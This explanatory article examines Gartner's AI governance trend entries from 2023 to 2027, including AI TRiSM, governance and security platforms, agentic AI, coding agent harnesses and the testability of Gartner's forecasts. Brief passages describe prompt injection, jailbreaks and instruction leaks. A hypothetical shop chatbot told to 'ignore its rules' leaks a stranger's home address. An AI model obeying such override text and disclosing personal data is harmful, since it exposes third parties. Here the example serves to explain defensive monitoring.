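# AI governance in Gartner's Top Strategic Technology Trends

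## What Gartner's annual trends list is

Top Strategic Technology Trends is an annual list of about ten technologies that Gartner, a research and advisory firm, thinks organizations should explore in the coming year. Gartner announces the list each October and names it for the following year, so the 2025 list came out in October 2024. Every edition since the 2023 list has had at least one entry on keeping an organization's own AI systems under control.

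Gartner is a publicly traded company based in Stamford, Connecticut. It sells research subscriptions, access to its analysts, consulting and conference tickets. Its subscribers include companies and public bodies that buy technology and the vendors that sell it to them. Gartner addresses the Trends list to both groups. In an FAQ about the 2026 list, Gartner (2025) advised vendors to view the trends as "priorities for execution in 2026".

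The list's main audience is the chief information officer (CIO), the executive responsible for an organization's information technology. Gartner's *FAQs* (2026) suggest that CIOs use the list to rank investments and explain their priorities to other executives. They add that not every organization needs every trend at once.

Gartner presents the list at IT Symposium/Xpo, its conference series for CIOs and other technology executives. The October event is in Orlando, Florida, and later ones are in Barcelona, Japan and India. Gartner counted over 7,000 CIOs and IT executives at Orlando in 2025. Gartner's *Signature Series* (2026), the session for the 2027 list, had a half-hour slot on the morning of October 20, 2026.

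### How Gartner chooses the ten

Gartner gave its clearest definition of a strategic technology trend in October 2017 (Gartner, 2017). The definition covers technologies that have "substantial disruptive potential" and are starting to move from an emerging state into wider use, as well as technologies that are growing fast, are highly volatile and will reach a tipping point within five years. *Top 10 Strategic Technology Trends for 2019* (2018) opens with the same wording, and Bangkok Post's *Top tech trends for 2020* gives much the same definition. Gartner left the definition out of its releases for the 2023 to 2026 lists, which refer only to trends that will drive "significant disruption and opportunity".

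The definition sets no thresholds for growth, disruption or tipping points, so the analysts have been able to choose very different kinds of trends. The 2024 list included platform engineering, which is building internal tools for a company's own programmers, and the 2025 list included brain-machine interfaces for office workers.

Gartner discloses very little about how it chooses the trends. One sentence in its *Top 10 Strategic Technology Trends for 2026* (2025), an e-book for CIOs, attributes the selection to the trends' "potential to drive innovation, strengthen resilience and elevate trust". Gartner's public releases don't include any rejected candidates, scores or weights.

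Judging from two hints, Gartner's list is most likely expert judgment, informed by what clients ask about. That can be valuable, but nobody outside Gartner can repeat the process. *Technology Trend Card Collection 2025* (Sugden, Jones and colleagues, 2024) offers clients the "trend cards" that Gartner uses to collect and share data on trends. Gene Alvarez, one of the four analysts behind the collection, presented the 2025 list. To explain why multiagent systems (groups of AI agents that work together) made the 2026 list, Gartner cites a 1,445% surge in client inquiries between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2025. It doesn't give the number of inquiries, and a rise from 20 to 309 would produce the same percentage.

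### Gartner's other lists and rankings

Press coverage often confuses Gartner's products with one another. The best known is probably the Hype Cycle, a curve on which Gartner places technologies by maturity, from first excitement through disappointment to routine use. A Hype Cycle covers one field and can include dozens of technologies, some of which Gartner expects to fail. The Trends list covers all of business technology and has about ten entries, all of which Gartner recommends looking into. Gartner refers readers to the Hype Cycles as separate research for following emerging technologies between lists.

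A Magic Quadrant ranks vendors within one product market by how well they execute and how complete their vision is. The Trends list does not rank vendors, though it occasionally mentions a product as an example.

Gartner's annual set of top strategic predictions is the publication most similar to the Trends list and the easiest to confuse with it. Gartner (2025) released the predictions for 2026 at the same Orlando conference, one day after the Trends list. The next set came out in September 2026, about a month before the 2027 Trends list. Each entry in the predictions consists only of a forecast. Gibson (2026), in *These are Gartner's top strategic predictions*, reports predictions that 80% of new applications in 2029 will be intentionally disposable and that insurers rather than regulators will drive AI governance by 2030. Some topics appear in both publications, such as disposable applications,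 which reappeared as a trend on the 2027 Trends list.

Gartner also publishes occasional lists of younger technologies. In April 2025, it named twelve "early-stage" disruptions for the next five years (Gartner, 2025). One was disinformation security, which had appeared on the 2025 Trends list six months earlier.

### What an entry contains

Entries in the public releases run to a paragraph or two. Industry cloud platforms, which made both the 2023 and 2024 lists, are a typical example. Gartner (2022) first defined them as packages of rented software, development tools and computing infrastructure, with modules for the needs of a particular industry. It then claimed that they would let customers adapt and innovate faster, bring products to market sooner and avoid dependence on one supplier. The entry ended with a dated forecast that more than 50% of enterprises would use such platforms by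 2027.

A year later, Gartner (2023) raised its forecast for 2027 to more than 70% and added that the share in 2023 was less than 15%. It did not mention the earlier forecast in the new release. A share of 60% in 2027 would fit the first forecast but not the second.

The e-books expand on the same material. For each 2026 trend, Gartner answers "What is it?" and "Why trending?", gives one or two forecasts, and adds a five-step action plan with tasks for the CIO, the IT department and the rest of the business.

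In the press releases, six of the ten entries on the 2023 list have a dated forecast, as do seven on the 2024 list, six on the 2025 list and seven on the 2026 list. These counts leave out entries that give a year but no definite quantity, such as sanctions "potentially running into the billions of dollars" by 2029. Some forecasts predict adoption, as with industry clouds, and a good survey could check those. Others predict a benefit for adopters. For the digital immune system, a set of practices for making software more resilient, Gartner predicted that organizations investing in it would cut downtime "by up to 80%" by 2025, a forecast consistent with any reduction from nothing to 80%.

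The wording can also vary between Gartner documents. *Top Strategic Technology Trends for 2023*, Gartner's e-book for that list, states that the digital immune system cuts downtime by 80%, without the "up to". In its release for the 2026 list, Gartner (2025) forecast that over 40% of "leading enterprises" would adopt hybrid computing, a mix of different processor types, by 2028. The 2026 e-book gives the figure as 40% of enterprises, without "leading". That is a much stronger claim, and anyone checking the forecast needs to know which group to survey.

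### The moving time horizon

Gartner ends each release by stating how far into the future its list extends, and this period has changed every year. For the 2023 list, Gartner expected disruption over the next five to ten years. The period was 36 months for the 2024 list, ten years for the 2025 list (Gartner, 2024), and five years for the 2026 list.

The figure varies even within one year. On the day of the 2023 release, Groombridge (2022), in *Gartner Top 10 Strategic Technology Trends for 2023*, wrote on Gartner's website that the same trends would affect strategies "in the coming three years". More recently, Gartner has attached time windows to parts of the list. The 2026 e-book sorts the trends into a "now" group, one to three years out, and a "near" group, three to five years out. For the 2027 list, *Gartner's top tech trends for 2027 expand—and constrain—AI capabilities* (Bednarz, 2026)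 describes three stages, the first of which has begun and will last one to three years. According to *Gartner发布2027十大技术趋势* (2026), an account of a press briefing by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, Gartner research vice president Arnold Gao gave the same one-to-three-year window to a second-stage trend, the AI coding agent harness. Gao also expected companies to need the harness less as models improve.

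This makes it hard to score a list as a whole. Counting from the announcements, the 2024 list's deadline was October 2026, while the 2023 list's falls between late 2027 and late 2032. AI trust, risk and security management (AI TRiSM) was on both lists, so it has two different deadlines. Critics of the 2023 list's metaverse entry can call it a failure by citing Groombridge's three years, which ended in October 2025, while defenders can cite the longer timeframe in the press release. There is also no agreed measure of the predicted outcome, "significant disruption and opportunity".

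The unsigned website *How Well Did Gartner's Predictions Actually Age?* tries to score every list since 2014, but it paraphrases the entries and often leaves out the forecast. For example, its version of the 2023 entry on industry clouds describes the product but omits the forecast of 50% by 2027. A score for that description can measure little more than whether such products exist.

The dated forecasts are better suited to testing because each has its own year, whatever the list's time horizon. A fair test would use the exact wording from one named document and, once the stated year arrives, compare it with data from a source other than Gartner.

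### The lists from 2023 to 2027

In the table below, an entry counts as AI governance if Gartner describes its main purpose as controlling how an organization's own AI systems behave or how its people use them. The analysts listed are those Gartner quoted in the announcement or pictured on stage. For the 2026 list, for example, Gartner (2025) published a photograph of Tori Paulman and Gene Alvarez presenting together.

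| Trends list | Announced | Analysts | Themes | AI governance entries | Borderline entries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | October 17, 2022 | Frances Karamouzis, David Groombridge | Optimize; scale; pioneer; with sustainability across all three | AI TRiSM | None |
| 2024 | October 16, 2023 | Chris Howard, Bart Willemsen | Protect your investment; rise of the builders; deliver the value | AI TRiSM | None |
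| 2025 | October 21, 2024 | Gene Alvarez | AI imperatives and risks; new frontiers of computing; human-machine synergy | AI governance platforms | Agentic AI; disinformation security |
| 2026 | October 20, 2025 | Gene Alvarez, Tori Paulman | The Architect; the Synthesist; the Vanguard | AI security platforms | Multiagent systems; digital provenance |
| 2027 | October 20, 2026 | Gene Alvarez | Leverage the nontextual AI frontier; govern the autonomous agent platform; architect durable agility | AI coding agent harness; AI agent identity | AI context platforms; autonomous exposure remediation |

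Agentic AI (systems that plan and act on their own toward a user's goals) and multiagent systems are borderline cases because they are the systems that need governing, and Gartner recommends them mainly for productivity. Disinformation security targets false information about an organization, which usually comes from outsiders and their AI tools. Digital provenance, the ability to verify where software, data and media came from, covers AI-generated content along with much else.

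The two borderline entries for 2027 are the AI context platform and autonomous exposure remediation. Gartner files both under "Govern the autonomous agent platform", but according to the definitions reported in *These are Gartner's top strategic technology trends for 2027* (Gibson, 2026), an AI context platform mainly supplies agents with the background knowledge they need for their work, and autonomous exposure remediation uses AI to find and fix security holes. The coding agent harness and AI agent identity fit the rule better. The harness is a control system for AI that writes software, and agent identity limits what each agent may access.

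The strict count is one entry a year for four years, then two. Counting by Gartner's own theme would give four in 2027, but its themes are only a loose guide. In the 2026 list, the Vanguard theme on trust, governance and security also includes geopatriation. This means moving data out of global public clouds because of political risk, and it has no particular connection to AI.

### Precursors before the 2023 list

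AI governance entered the list gradually. According to the summaries in *How Well Did Gartner's Predictions Actually Age?*, the 2019 list, announced in October 2018, already had an entry called digital ethics and privacy. In it, Gartner warned of growing public and government scrutiny of data use and AI bias. AI was one of several concerns in the entry, which was closer to a statement of principle than to a kind of product.

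The 2020 list had two relevant entries. "Transparency and traceability" covered the pressure on organizations to be open about how they use data and AI. "AI security" covered both how AI can help defenders and how it creates new openings for attack, so only part of it would meet the rule above.

AI engineering appeared next, on the 2021 and 2022 lists, which had nine and twelve entries rather than ten. It aimed to move AI models from the laboratory into reliable everyday use. Both versions included model governance, meaning oversight of models from development through deployment, and the 2022 version added responsible AI practices.

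When AI TRiSM appeared in October 2022, Groombridge said it supported model governance, fairness, reliability and data protection, and included methods for explaining AI results and managing AI security. Nearly all of this had been on an earlier list in some form, but Gartner now grouped it under one name and made governance, previously a component of AI engineering, an entry of its own.

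## AI trust, risk and security management and AI governance platforms

AI trust, risk and security management (AI TRiSM) is Gartner's name for the practices and tools that keep an organization's AI reliable and secure and protect data. AI governance platforms, which replaced AI TRiSM on the 2025 Trends list, are one part of it. The AI security platforms on the 2026 list overlap with both.

### What AI TRiSM covers

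In its 2023 list, published in October 2022, Gartner presented AI TRiSM mostly as an organizational matter. It wrote that companies needed new capabilities to keep models reliable and secure and to protect data, and that different business units would have to work together on this. The entry named no tools. In *What It Takes to Make AI Safe and Effective*, Gartner analyst Avivah Litan gave a definition close to Groombridge's but added model operations and resistance to attacks.

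For the 2024 list, in October 2023, Gartner defined AI TRiSM by five kinds of tools:

- ModelOps is the routine work of running models once someone has built them. A team keeps track of versions, tests each new one before release and goes back to the old one if something breaks.
- Data protection keeps personal or confidential data out of the wrong places, for example by masking account numbers before a prompt goes to an outside company.
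- AI-specific security deals with attacks that ordinary security software tends to miss. An attacker might corrupt a model's training data, or hide an instruction in a document that a chatbot will read (prompt injection).
- Model monitoring looks for unintended results and for drift. In data drift, the inputs change: a loan model trained when interest rates were low starts to see applicants who face high ones. In model drift, the predictions themselves get worse over time.
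- Controls on inputs and outputs are for models that belong to someone else. A company that rents a model usually can't inspect it, but it can filter what its staff send and check what comes back.

Gartner has since shifted the emphasis to runtime, when an AI system is in use. Gartner's *Tackling Trust, Risk and Security in AI Models* lists "AI runtime inspection and enforcement" alongside AI governance, information governance, infrastructure and conventional security. Monitaur, a software vendor that distributes Gartner's 2025 guide to this market, describes four layers in its *Market guide for AI trust, risk, and security management (TRiSM)*. Only governance and runtime enforcement are new to AI, and these two are partly merging into one market. Gartner's *AI Governance Requires More Than Policies* argues for the shift on the grounds that a written policy sets expectations but can't stop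 a system from breaking them.

This change in the definition makes the forecasts harder to test, because a company that "applied AI TRiSM" might have set up a committee in 2022 or bought a filter in 2025.

### The survey behind the 2023 entry

The 2023 entry opens with the statistic that 41% of organizations in the US, the UK and Germany had experienced an AI privacy breach or security incident. Gartner gave no date or sample size, but the figure almost certainly comes from a survey it described two months earlier. Gartner (2022) surveyed 699 people online in the same three countries from October through December 2021 and got the same 41%. All of them worked at organizations that had deployed AI or intended to within three years.

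The survey ended almost a year before ChatGPT came out. Respondents reported any past incident they knew of, however old, so the 41% is not an annual rate. It also excludes incidents they hadn't noticed. Of the organizations that reported an incident, 60% said an internal party had compromised data, which suggests that many cases had more to do with staff than with outsiders attacking a model.

In a more recent survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, conducted from March to May 2025, 32% reported an attack on an AI application through its prompt in the previous 12 months (Gartner, 2025). The figure includes attacks that did no damage, so it can't show whether AI security has improved since 2021.

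Gartner also found in the 2021 survey that organizations which actively managed AI risk, privacy and security moved more projects from proof of concept into production and got more business value from them. The entry doesn't give the size of either difference. Litan went further and wrote that organizations that don't manage AI risk are "much more likely" to suffer bad outcomes and breaches.

Risk management may well help, since a team that finds a flaw early can fix it before someone cancels the project. But a company with skilled engineers and a large budget will probably have both better projects and better risk management, even if neither affects the other. Later work by Gartner (2025) points to such a common cause. It surveyed 432 people in late 2024 and found that 45% of leaders at organizations with high AI maturity kept AI projects in production for three years or more, compared with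 20% at low-maturity ones. Gartner credited governance, but also engineering practices and the choice of projects.

The causation could also run the other way. According to FutureCIO, most enterprises struggle to get models into production and treat trust and risk management as an afterthought. If so, companies whose projects have already succeeded are more likely to manage risk. To separate these explanations, Gartner would need to follow similar companies before and after some of them start managing AI risk. A large company could run a better test by introducing the practices in randomly chosen departments first.

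### Governance platforms and security platforms

AI governance platforms are software that organizations use to set and enforce their AI policies and to explain and document their AI systems. In its 2025 list, published in October 2024, Gartner described them as part of its "evolving" TRiSM framework and said they are used to manage the legal, ethical and operational performance of AI.

*AI Governance Platforms Reviews and Ratings*, a page on Gartner's user review site, Peer Insights, defined the platforms by eight required features as of November 2025. The most basic was an inventory of every AI system in the organization, with its owner, purpose and data sources. Others included approval workflows, audit trails, evidence for regulators and automatic enforcement of policies at runtime. The page listed 54 products in 2026. Microsoft Purview had the most ratings, with 11, and most products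 had none.

AI security platforms protect AI applications against prompt injection, data leakage and unauthorized agent actions. In its 2026 trends list, from October 2025, Gartner stressed that these platforms cover both purchased AI services and applications built in-house. Cato Networks, a security vendor that offers customers the Gartner report on this trend, calls the two parts AI usage control and AI application security. Usage control governs which outside AI services employees may use and what they may paste into them, while application security protects the company's own chatbots and agents. In a conference session, Gartner (2026) also listed jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's rules) and leaks of a chatbot's hidden instructions as threats.

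Suppose an online shop's chatbot can look up orders. A customer tells it to ignore its rules and show the last delivery, and it replies with a stranger's name and home address.

Suppose a customer uses prompt injection to get a home address from a shop's chatbot. An AI security platform monitors the conversation and could flag the customer's message as prompt injection or block the reply containing the address. A governance platform mainly keeps records about the chatbot, including who owns it, who approved its access to the order database, and whether the risk assessment considered home addresses. After a leak, the shop would use those records to answer a regulator and to find other chatbots with the same access.

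AI TRiSM is the whole effort, including work that neither product does. The best fix here is probably a plain database permission that lets the chatbot read only the logged-in customer's orders. Someone from security has to propose it, and someone from the business has to accept that the chatbot will answer fewer questions.

In practice, the two kinds of product overlap. Gartner lists runtime guardrails against data leakage as a required feature of governance platforms, so a governance platform might have blocked the address too.

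### How TRiSM differs from the NIST framework and alignment research

The best-known public counterpart to TRiSM is the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for any organization that builds or uses AI. Its four functions are, roughly, to assign responsibility (govern), work out where a system could do harm and to whom (map), assess those risks (measure) and act on them (manage). The framework covers harm to individuals, society and the environment, whereas Gartner writes mostly about harm to the company using the AI. Unlike Gartner, NIST doesn't define a product category, but Gartner expects governance platforms to help customers follow the NIST framework. NIST is revising the framework after the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

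Alignment research is more distantly related to TRiSM. It concerns what a model is trained to do, such as whether a shop's chatbot would refuse to give out a stranger's address even with no filter in place. TRiSM adds controls around a model without changing the model itself. For most companies that is the only option, because they rent their models from a few developers and have little say in the training.

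### How large the market is

Gartner published two different estimates of 2026 spending on AI governance platforms. In February, *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) put it at $492 million, rising to more than $1 billion by 2030. In an August release, Gartner (2026) put it at $275 million, rising to $462 million in 2027, which is still below the February estimate for 2026.

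Gartner doesn't explain the change. One plausible reason is that the August estimate divides a larger market, "securing AI", into segments, some of which do similar things. It has separate lines for AI application security ($508 million in 2026), AI usage control ($433 million) and AI gateways ($251 million), which check traffic between applications and models. Almost half of the $2.8 billion total is listed as "other".

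Gartner (2026) expects customers to spend $64 billion on AI models and platforms in 2026. Estimated spending on governance platforms is 0.4% of that amount using the August estimate and 0.8% using the February one.

The research firm Forrester, a rival of Gartner, forecasts a market of $15.8 billion by 2030 in *AI Governance Software Spend Will See 30% CAGR From 2024 To 2030*, almost 16 times Gartner's $1 billion. Forrester expects slower growth than Gartner, 30% a year against 68% for 2027, but from a much larger base. Its forecast implies a market of about $3.3 billion in 2024, while Gartner's August table implies about $155 million in 2025. These estimates of past spending are so far apart that the two firms must be counting different things. Forrester expects governance tools for models, data, privacy and cybersecurity to merge, and its total probably includes many of them.

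Forrester's definitions elsewhere are closer to Gartner's. According to Spotlight's *How does Forrester define the AI Governance Solutions market in 2025?*, Forrester's 2025 product comparison covers tools that keep an inventory of AI systems, assess their risks and support audits. In a separate post, Forrester defines "responsible AI solutions" as software that makes AI explainable, accountable and trustworthy, and complains of "many different offerings all labeled as 'AI governance'".

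Gartner now treats governance platforms as an established market. It published its first Magic Quadrant for them in July 2026, according to the vendor Trustible (2026), and the companion study scored 13 vendors, according to Holistic AI, another vendor. AI TRiSM as a whole is less established. A Gartner Hype Cycle from the same month places it two to five years from mainstream adoption, according to Software Strategies Blog (2026), a personal blog on enterprise software. AI TRiSM had first appeared on the Trends list almost four years earlier.

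### Whether the platforms work

The main evidence that governance platforms work is a Gartner survey of 360 organizations in the second quarter of 2025. Gartner reported in February 2026 that organizations with such a platform were 3.4 times more likely to achieve "high effectiveness" in AI governance.

Two earlier releases appear to describe the same survey. Gartner (2025) reports a sample of 360 respondents at organizations with at least 250 employees, in every industry except IT software, across North America, Europe and Asia/Pacific. Gartner (2025) describes the respondents as IT leaders involved in rolling out generative AI tools. Only 23% were very confident that their organization could manage security and governance in those rollouts.

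The 3.4 ratio is weak evidence that the platforms improve governance. Gartner doesn't give the underlying percentages, so the ratio could mean 68% against 20%, or 7% against 2%. The respondents seem to have rated their own organizations, and some had probably helped choose the platform. A company that cares enough about governance to buy dedicated software is also likely to be better at it anyway.

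Such ratios can mislead. In the same survey, organizations that could expand generative AI beyond low-risk and trusted users were 3.3 times more likely to report higher value from it. Companies usually expand a tool because it is already working, so the value may well have come first, though Gartner presents expansion as a practice to adopt. The ratio for buying third-party governance products was 1.9, about the same as the 2.0 for giving staff role-specific guidance, which is presumably cheaper.

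Organizations also do not always use the rules or software they have. According to Software Strategies Blog, Gartner found in a 2026 survey that 34% of organizations had well-defined AI governance policies but followed them only partly, and another 22% had basic or ad hoc ones.

Academic research has not yet shown whether TRiSM controls prevent harm. In *TRiSM for Agentic AI*, Raza, Sapkota and colleagues (2025) reviewed 180 studies and adapted Gartner's framework to groups of AI agents built on language models. They sort the controls into explainability, ModelOps, security, privacy and governance, and describe threats that a single chatbot doesn't face, such as a malicious prompt that spreads from one agent to the next. They call the paper a conceptual survey and ran no benchmark tests. They also propose two metrics, for how well agents collaborate and how well they use tools, but neither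 measures whether the controls prevent harm.

### Testing the forecasts

Gartner attached four main dated forecasts to these entries. Two of them have effectively reached their deadline.

The oldest prediction is that organizations which put AI transparency, trust and security into practice would see a 50% improvement in adoption, business goals and user acceptance by 2026. Litan gave it in the article on TRiSM, and Gartner (2023) repeated it at a London conference that September, but it wasn't in the press release for either list. It can't be scored as written, because if 40% of staff use an AI tool, a 50% improvement could mean a rise to 60% or to 90%. Gartner also didn't make clear whether all three outcomes had to improve by that much, or whom these organizations were being compared with.

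Testing Gartner's earlier forecast would have required setting measures in 2023, such as the share of eligible staff using a tool each week, the share of projects that hit the target set at approval, and the score on a standard user questionnaire. Organizations that adopted TRiSM could then have been compared with similar ones that didn't. The 2025 survey of 360 organizations covers governance effectiveness and business value, which are different measures. Software Strategies Blog reports a newer Gartner forecast that enterprises with AI governance will outperform ungoverned competitors in AI adoption by 25% by 2029. This forecast is more modest and at least specifies a comparison group.

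In 2023, for its 2024 list, Gartner predicted that by 2026 enterprises applying TRiSM controls would make more accurate decisions by eliminating "up to 80%" of faulty and illegitimate information. As in the digital immune system forecast, "up to" sets no minimum, so a company that cut faulty information by 30% would satisfy the prediction. In February 2025, Gartner (2025) restated the 2026 forecast as "at least 50% less" inaccurate or illegitimate information consumed. The restatement is better because it sets a minimum, which a 30% cut would miss.

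A fair test would run the same questions through an AI system with the controls on and off, and have reviewers mark the errors without knowing whether the controls were on. They would also need to count the good answers lost, because a filter could eliminate all faulty information by blocking everything. Finding out whether decisions then improve would require a separate measure.

In its 2025 list, Gartner predicts that by 2028, organizations with comprehensive AI governance platforms will have 40% fewer AI-related ethical incidents than those without. The prediction includes a comparison group, a quantity and a date, but it is hard to test because nobody observes all the incidents. Governance platforms also help find incidents, so organizations that use them could record more even if they had fewer.

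A hypothetical company has 100 ethical incidents a year and detects 30% of them, so its log shows 30. It then installs a platform that cuts the true number to 60, the 40% reduction Gartner predicts, and raises detection to 80%. The log now shows 48 incidents, 60% more than before, even though fewer occurred. With 60 true incidents, the log would show an improvement only if detection stayed below 50%.

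Low detection is a realistic assumption, since Gartner (2026) warns that attacks which use AI to infer private facts from harmless-looking data often evade conventional detection. Gartner also doesn't define an ethical incident in the entry, which matters for counting them. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards. *Gartner Warns of 40% Data Breaches from Cross-Border GenAI Misuse* (OECD, 2025) shows the monitor's AI-generated label for a Gartner forecast as "AI Hazard", though no breach had occurred. A count that combined hazards with incidents would therefore include the press release containing that forecast.

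Outside auditors could check the forecast by randomly sampling AI decisions at organizations with and without platforms, using the same written definition of an incident, and reporting incidents per 10,000 decisions. They would need a rate rather than a total because organizations that buy platforms probably use more AI. A cheaper method is to plant test incidents and count how many are caught. If the invented company catches 40 of 50, its detection rate is about 80%, and its 48 recorded incidents imply that about 60 occurred.

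In a more precise forecast on a related subject, Gartner (2026) predicts that 25% of enterprise generative AI applications will have at least five minor security incidents a year by 2028, up from 9% in 2025. The forecast includes a unit, a threshold and a baseline, although better detection would also raise this percentage.

The 2026 list's forecast that over 50% of enterprises will use AI security platforms by 2028 is the easiest of the four to check. *Emerging Tech Impact Radar*, a page by the vendor Palo Alto Networks for a Gartner report, puts use at less than 10% in 2025 and forecasts more than 60% by 2030. Most of the growth would have to come in the first three years.

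A representative survey could settle this, but the answer will depend heavily on what counts as a platform. In April 2023, Gartner (2023) polled 150 IT and security leaders at organizations using, planning or exploring generative AI, and 34% said they were already using or implementing AI application security tools. That is more than three times the share Gartner gives for platforms two years later. The samples differ, and a single tool is also much easier to adopt than a platform. In March 2026, Gartner (2026) restated the forecast to require that platforms secure third-party AI services and protect custom-built applications, a stricter test than the original "protect their AI investments".

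The forecast will probably come true if its terms are defined loosely. Gartner expects large cybersecurity companies to buy the startups in this field and broaden their own products, so many enterprises could get AI security features in software they already own. A good survey would therefore ask enterprises whether they have switched these features on and whether the features cover both kinds of AI.

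## Agentic AI and disinformation security

The 2025 Trends list, announced in October 2024, included two borderline cases of AI governance, agentic AI and disinformation security. A whole theme of the 2027 list is about agents, while disinformation security hasn't appeared on a list since.

### What counts as agentic AI

In its release for the 2025 list, Gartner defined agentic AI as systems that "autonomously plan and take actions to meet user-defined goals". Gartner's e-book for the same list uses a looser definition, covering programs designed to make decisions and act independently to achieve specific goals. In the e-book, planning is only one of several features, alongside memory and the use of tools, according to CRN's *Gartner's Top 10 Tech Trends Of 2025*.

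A spam filter meets the looser definition because it classifies messages as junk and moves them to another folder without anyone approving each decision. It fails the stricter one because it doesn't plan. An automatic fraud block on a bank card also meets only the looser definition, even though a wrong decision can leave a traveler unable to pay for a hotel. An agent that issues refunds meets both. Given a complaint about a broken lamp, it might look up the order, request a photo, check the shop's policy, and issue the refund or refer the case to a person, depending on what it finds.

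Gartner predicted that agentic AI would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions autonomously by 2028, up from 0% in 2024. Computers were already making plenty of decisions at work in 2024. Gartner analyst Jasleen Kaur Sindhu, quoted by CRN, said AI is "often behind" fraud detection and loan approvals in banking apps. The 0% is therefore right only under the stricter definition, which excludes such systems.

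This exclusion can greatly affect the percentage. Suppose a bank's staff make 50,000 decisions a day and its fraud system approves or blocks a million card payments. If the payments count, software already makes 95% of the decisions. If the bank then replaced the fraud system with an agent that investigates payments in several steps, the agentic share could rise from 0% to 95% even though employees still made the same 50,000 decisions.

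Gartner also doesn't define what counts as one decision, so the lamp refund could be one or four. A fair test would list decisions that people made in 2024, such as approving a refund or scheduling a repair, and measure how many of them agents make without approval in 2028. The list would exclude spam filtering and fraud blocking because they were already automated.

### Canceled projects and agent washing

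In June 2025, Gartner predicted that organizations would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. It repeated the 15% forecast in the same release. Both predictions can come true because the 40% refers to projects and the 15% to decisions. A company could cancel four of its ten agent projects and still have agents make 15% of its decisions if one of the remaining six handled most of its customer service.

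The 40% cancellation forecast is also less dramatic when compared with Gartner's prediction a year earlier that companies would abandon at least 30% of generative AI projects after the proof of concept by the end of 2025. The newer forecast covers a longer period, so a somewhat higher figure is not surprising.

Gartner complained in the June release about "agent washing", the relabeling of chatbots, AI assistants and older process automation as agents. It estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of agentic AI vendors were genuine. Agent washing makes both forecasts harder to test. A survey that lets companies decide what an agent is will count relabeled chatbots as agentic AI, and dropping those chatbots will add to the cancellations.

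### How much code agents write

Some of the best recent figures on agent use come from programming, because agents often leave a visible mark on the code they submit. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, reports data from GitHub, the largest code-hosting site. Agents drafted over 40% of pull requests (proposals to change a project's code) in September 2026, up from 17% in March. The number of agent-drafted requests grew about sixfold over the same period, to 110 million.

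By these figures, pull requests without a detected agent also grew, from about 90 million to as many as 165 million. Either agents were mostly adding to human work, or GitHub missed many of them. GitHub treats its count as a minimum. The count can't show whether the 15% forecast is on track, because programming is only one kind of work and someone normally still has to accept a pull request.

Gartner's 2027 list, announced in October 2026, includes a forecast for the end of that same year. Lee (2026) reports in *가트너 2027 기술 트렌드 10개, 넷은 AI 에이전트 관리 기술* that Gartner predicted autonomous coding agents would generate 20% of public commits (saved changes to code) by then. The forecast's wording is uncertain because Lee, who writes on a Korean blog, relied on press coverage without having seen Gartner's release, and 智东西 gives a different forecast for the same entry.

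The number was already in circulation. In February, *Claude Code is the Inflection Point* (O'Laughlin, Ontiveros and Nanos, 2026) estimated that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote 4% of public commits on GitHub, and expected it to pass 20% of daily commits by the end of the year. Gartner's version is easier to meet because it covers every agent.

GitHub's 40% is a share of pull requests, not commits, so it doesn't establish a pass. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) attributes 136.1 million commits and pull requests on public GitHub to agents, 77% of them to Claude Code. That total combines the two units, so it doesn't give a share of commits either. Lee cites a separate Amplifying finding that 19.4% of public pull requests in August 2026 carried agents' marks.

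To check the forecast, someone would need to calculate what share of public commits from the end of December carry an agent's mark. A share above 20% would confirm the forecast, but 15% would not disprove it, because developers can submit an agent's work under their own names. The forecast is probably at least close, given how fast agents' share of pull requests grew over the summer.

### From single agents to multiagent systems

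In its 2026 list, announced in October 2025, Gartner moved on to multiagent systems, in which several agents interact to achieve individual or shared goals. The agents can run in one environment or come from different developers. In the refund example, one agent could read the complaint, another check for fraud and a third send the money.

Gene Alvarez argued in the release that specialized agents reduce risk because an organization can reuse ones that already work. That is plausible for a well-tested fraud checker. But a payment agent may receive only another agent's message, not the customer's complaint, so a mistake early in the chain can go unnoticed. The release gives no dated forecast for this entry.

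Four entries on the 2027 list deal with running and constraining agents. Lee treats two of them, AI context platforms and AI agent identity, as the next step after multiagent systems, but notes that this is an interpretation and that Gartner didn't link the lists this way.

### Context platforms, coding harnesses and automatic repairs

An AI context platform supplies agents with knowledge about the business. An agent needs definitions that a new employee would soon pick up, for example that an "active customer" is someone who ordered in the past year. It also needs live data, such as today's stock. According to 智东西, the platform connects these definitions to the data by giving each term one agreed meaning across a company's systems. 陶 (2026) reports in *三道菜”看懂2027* that Gartner's Arnold Gao compares today's AI to a brilliant employee with three seconds of memory of the company. Gao advises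 companies to buy open products that work with others, because the market is still immature.

Gibson reports Gartner's forecast that by 2027, organizations that prioritize these shared meanings will raise agents' accuracy by up to 80% and cut costs by up to 60%. Because of the "up to", the forecast sets no minimum for either figure. An 80% improvement is also impossible for agents that are already fairly accurate. An agent that gets 50 of 100 tasks right could improve by 80%, to 90, but one that already gets 60 right would have to reach 108.

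A coding agent harness is a closed-loop control system, in which the results of each step feed into the next. It sets which information and tools an agent can use and what the agent must deliver. When the agent submits code, the harness might run tests, send back any failures and involve a person only once the code passes. According to 陶, Gao wants developers to be in charge of the harness and to write the company's coding standards and past mistakes into it.

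Gartner's claim that without a harness, manual checking "completely erases productivity gains" is too strong as a general rule, since some changes take seconds to check. But agents do add reviewing work. Rojas reports that 87% of agent-drafted pull requests change several files, compared with 79% of other pull requests. In May 2026, Gartner (2026) had already predicted that by 2027, over 65% of engineering teams using agentic coding would treat their usual code editors as optional and leave control and validation to automated platforms.

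智东西 reports a forecast that companies using a harness will have 60% fewer defects in released software by 2028. It isn't clear whether this means fewer defects in total or fewer per unit of code. Commits on GitHub rose from 12.9 billion to 34.3 billion in a year. A company whose commits grew at that rate would release about 6% more total defects, even with 60% fewer per commit.

Autonomous exposure remediation software finds security holes, ranks them, tests a patch and installs it. It can also use a virtual patch, typically a rule that blocks an attack without changing the vulnerable program. Companies take an average of about 50 days to fix a hole, according to 陶.

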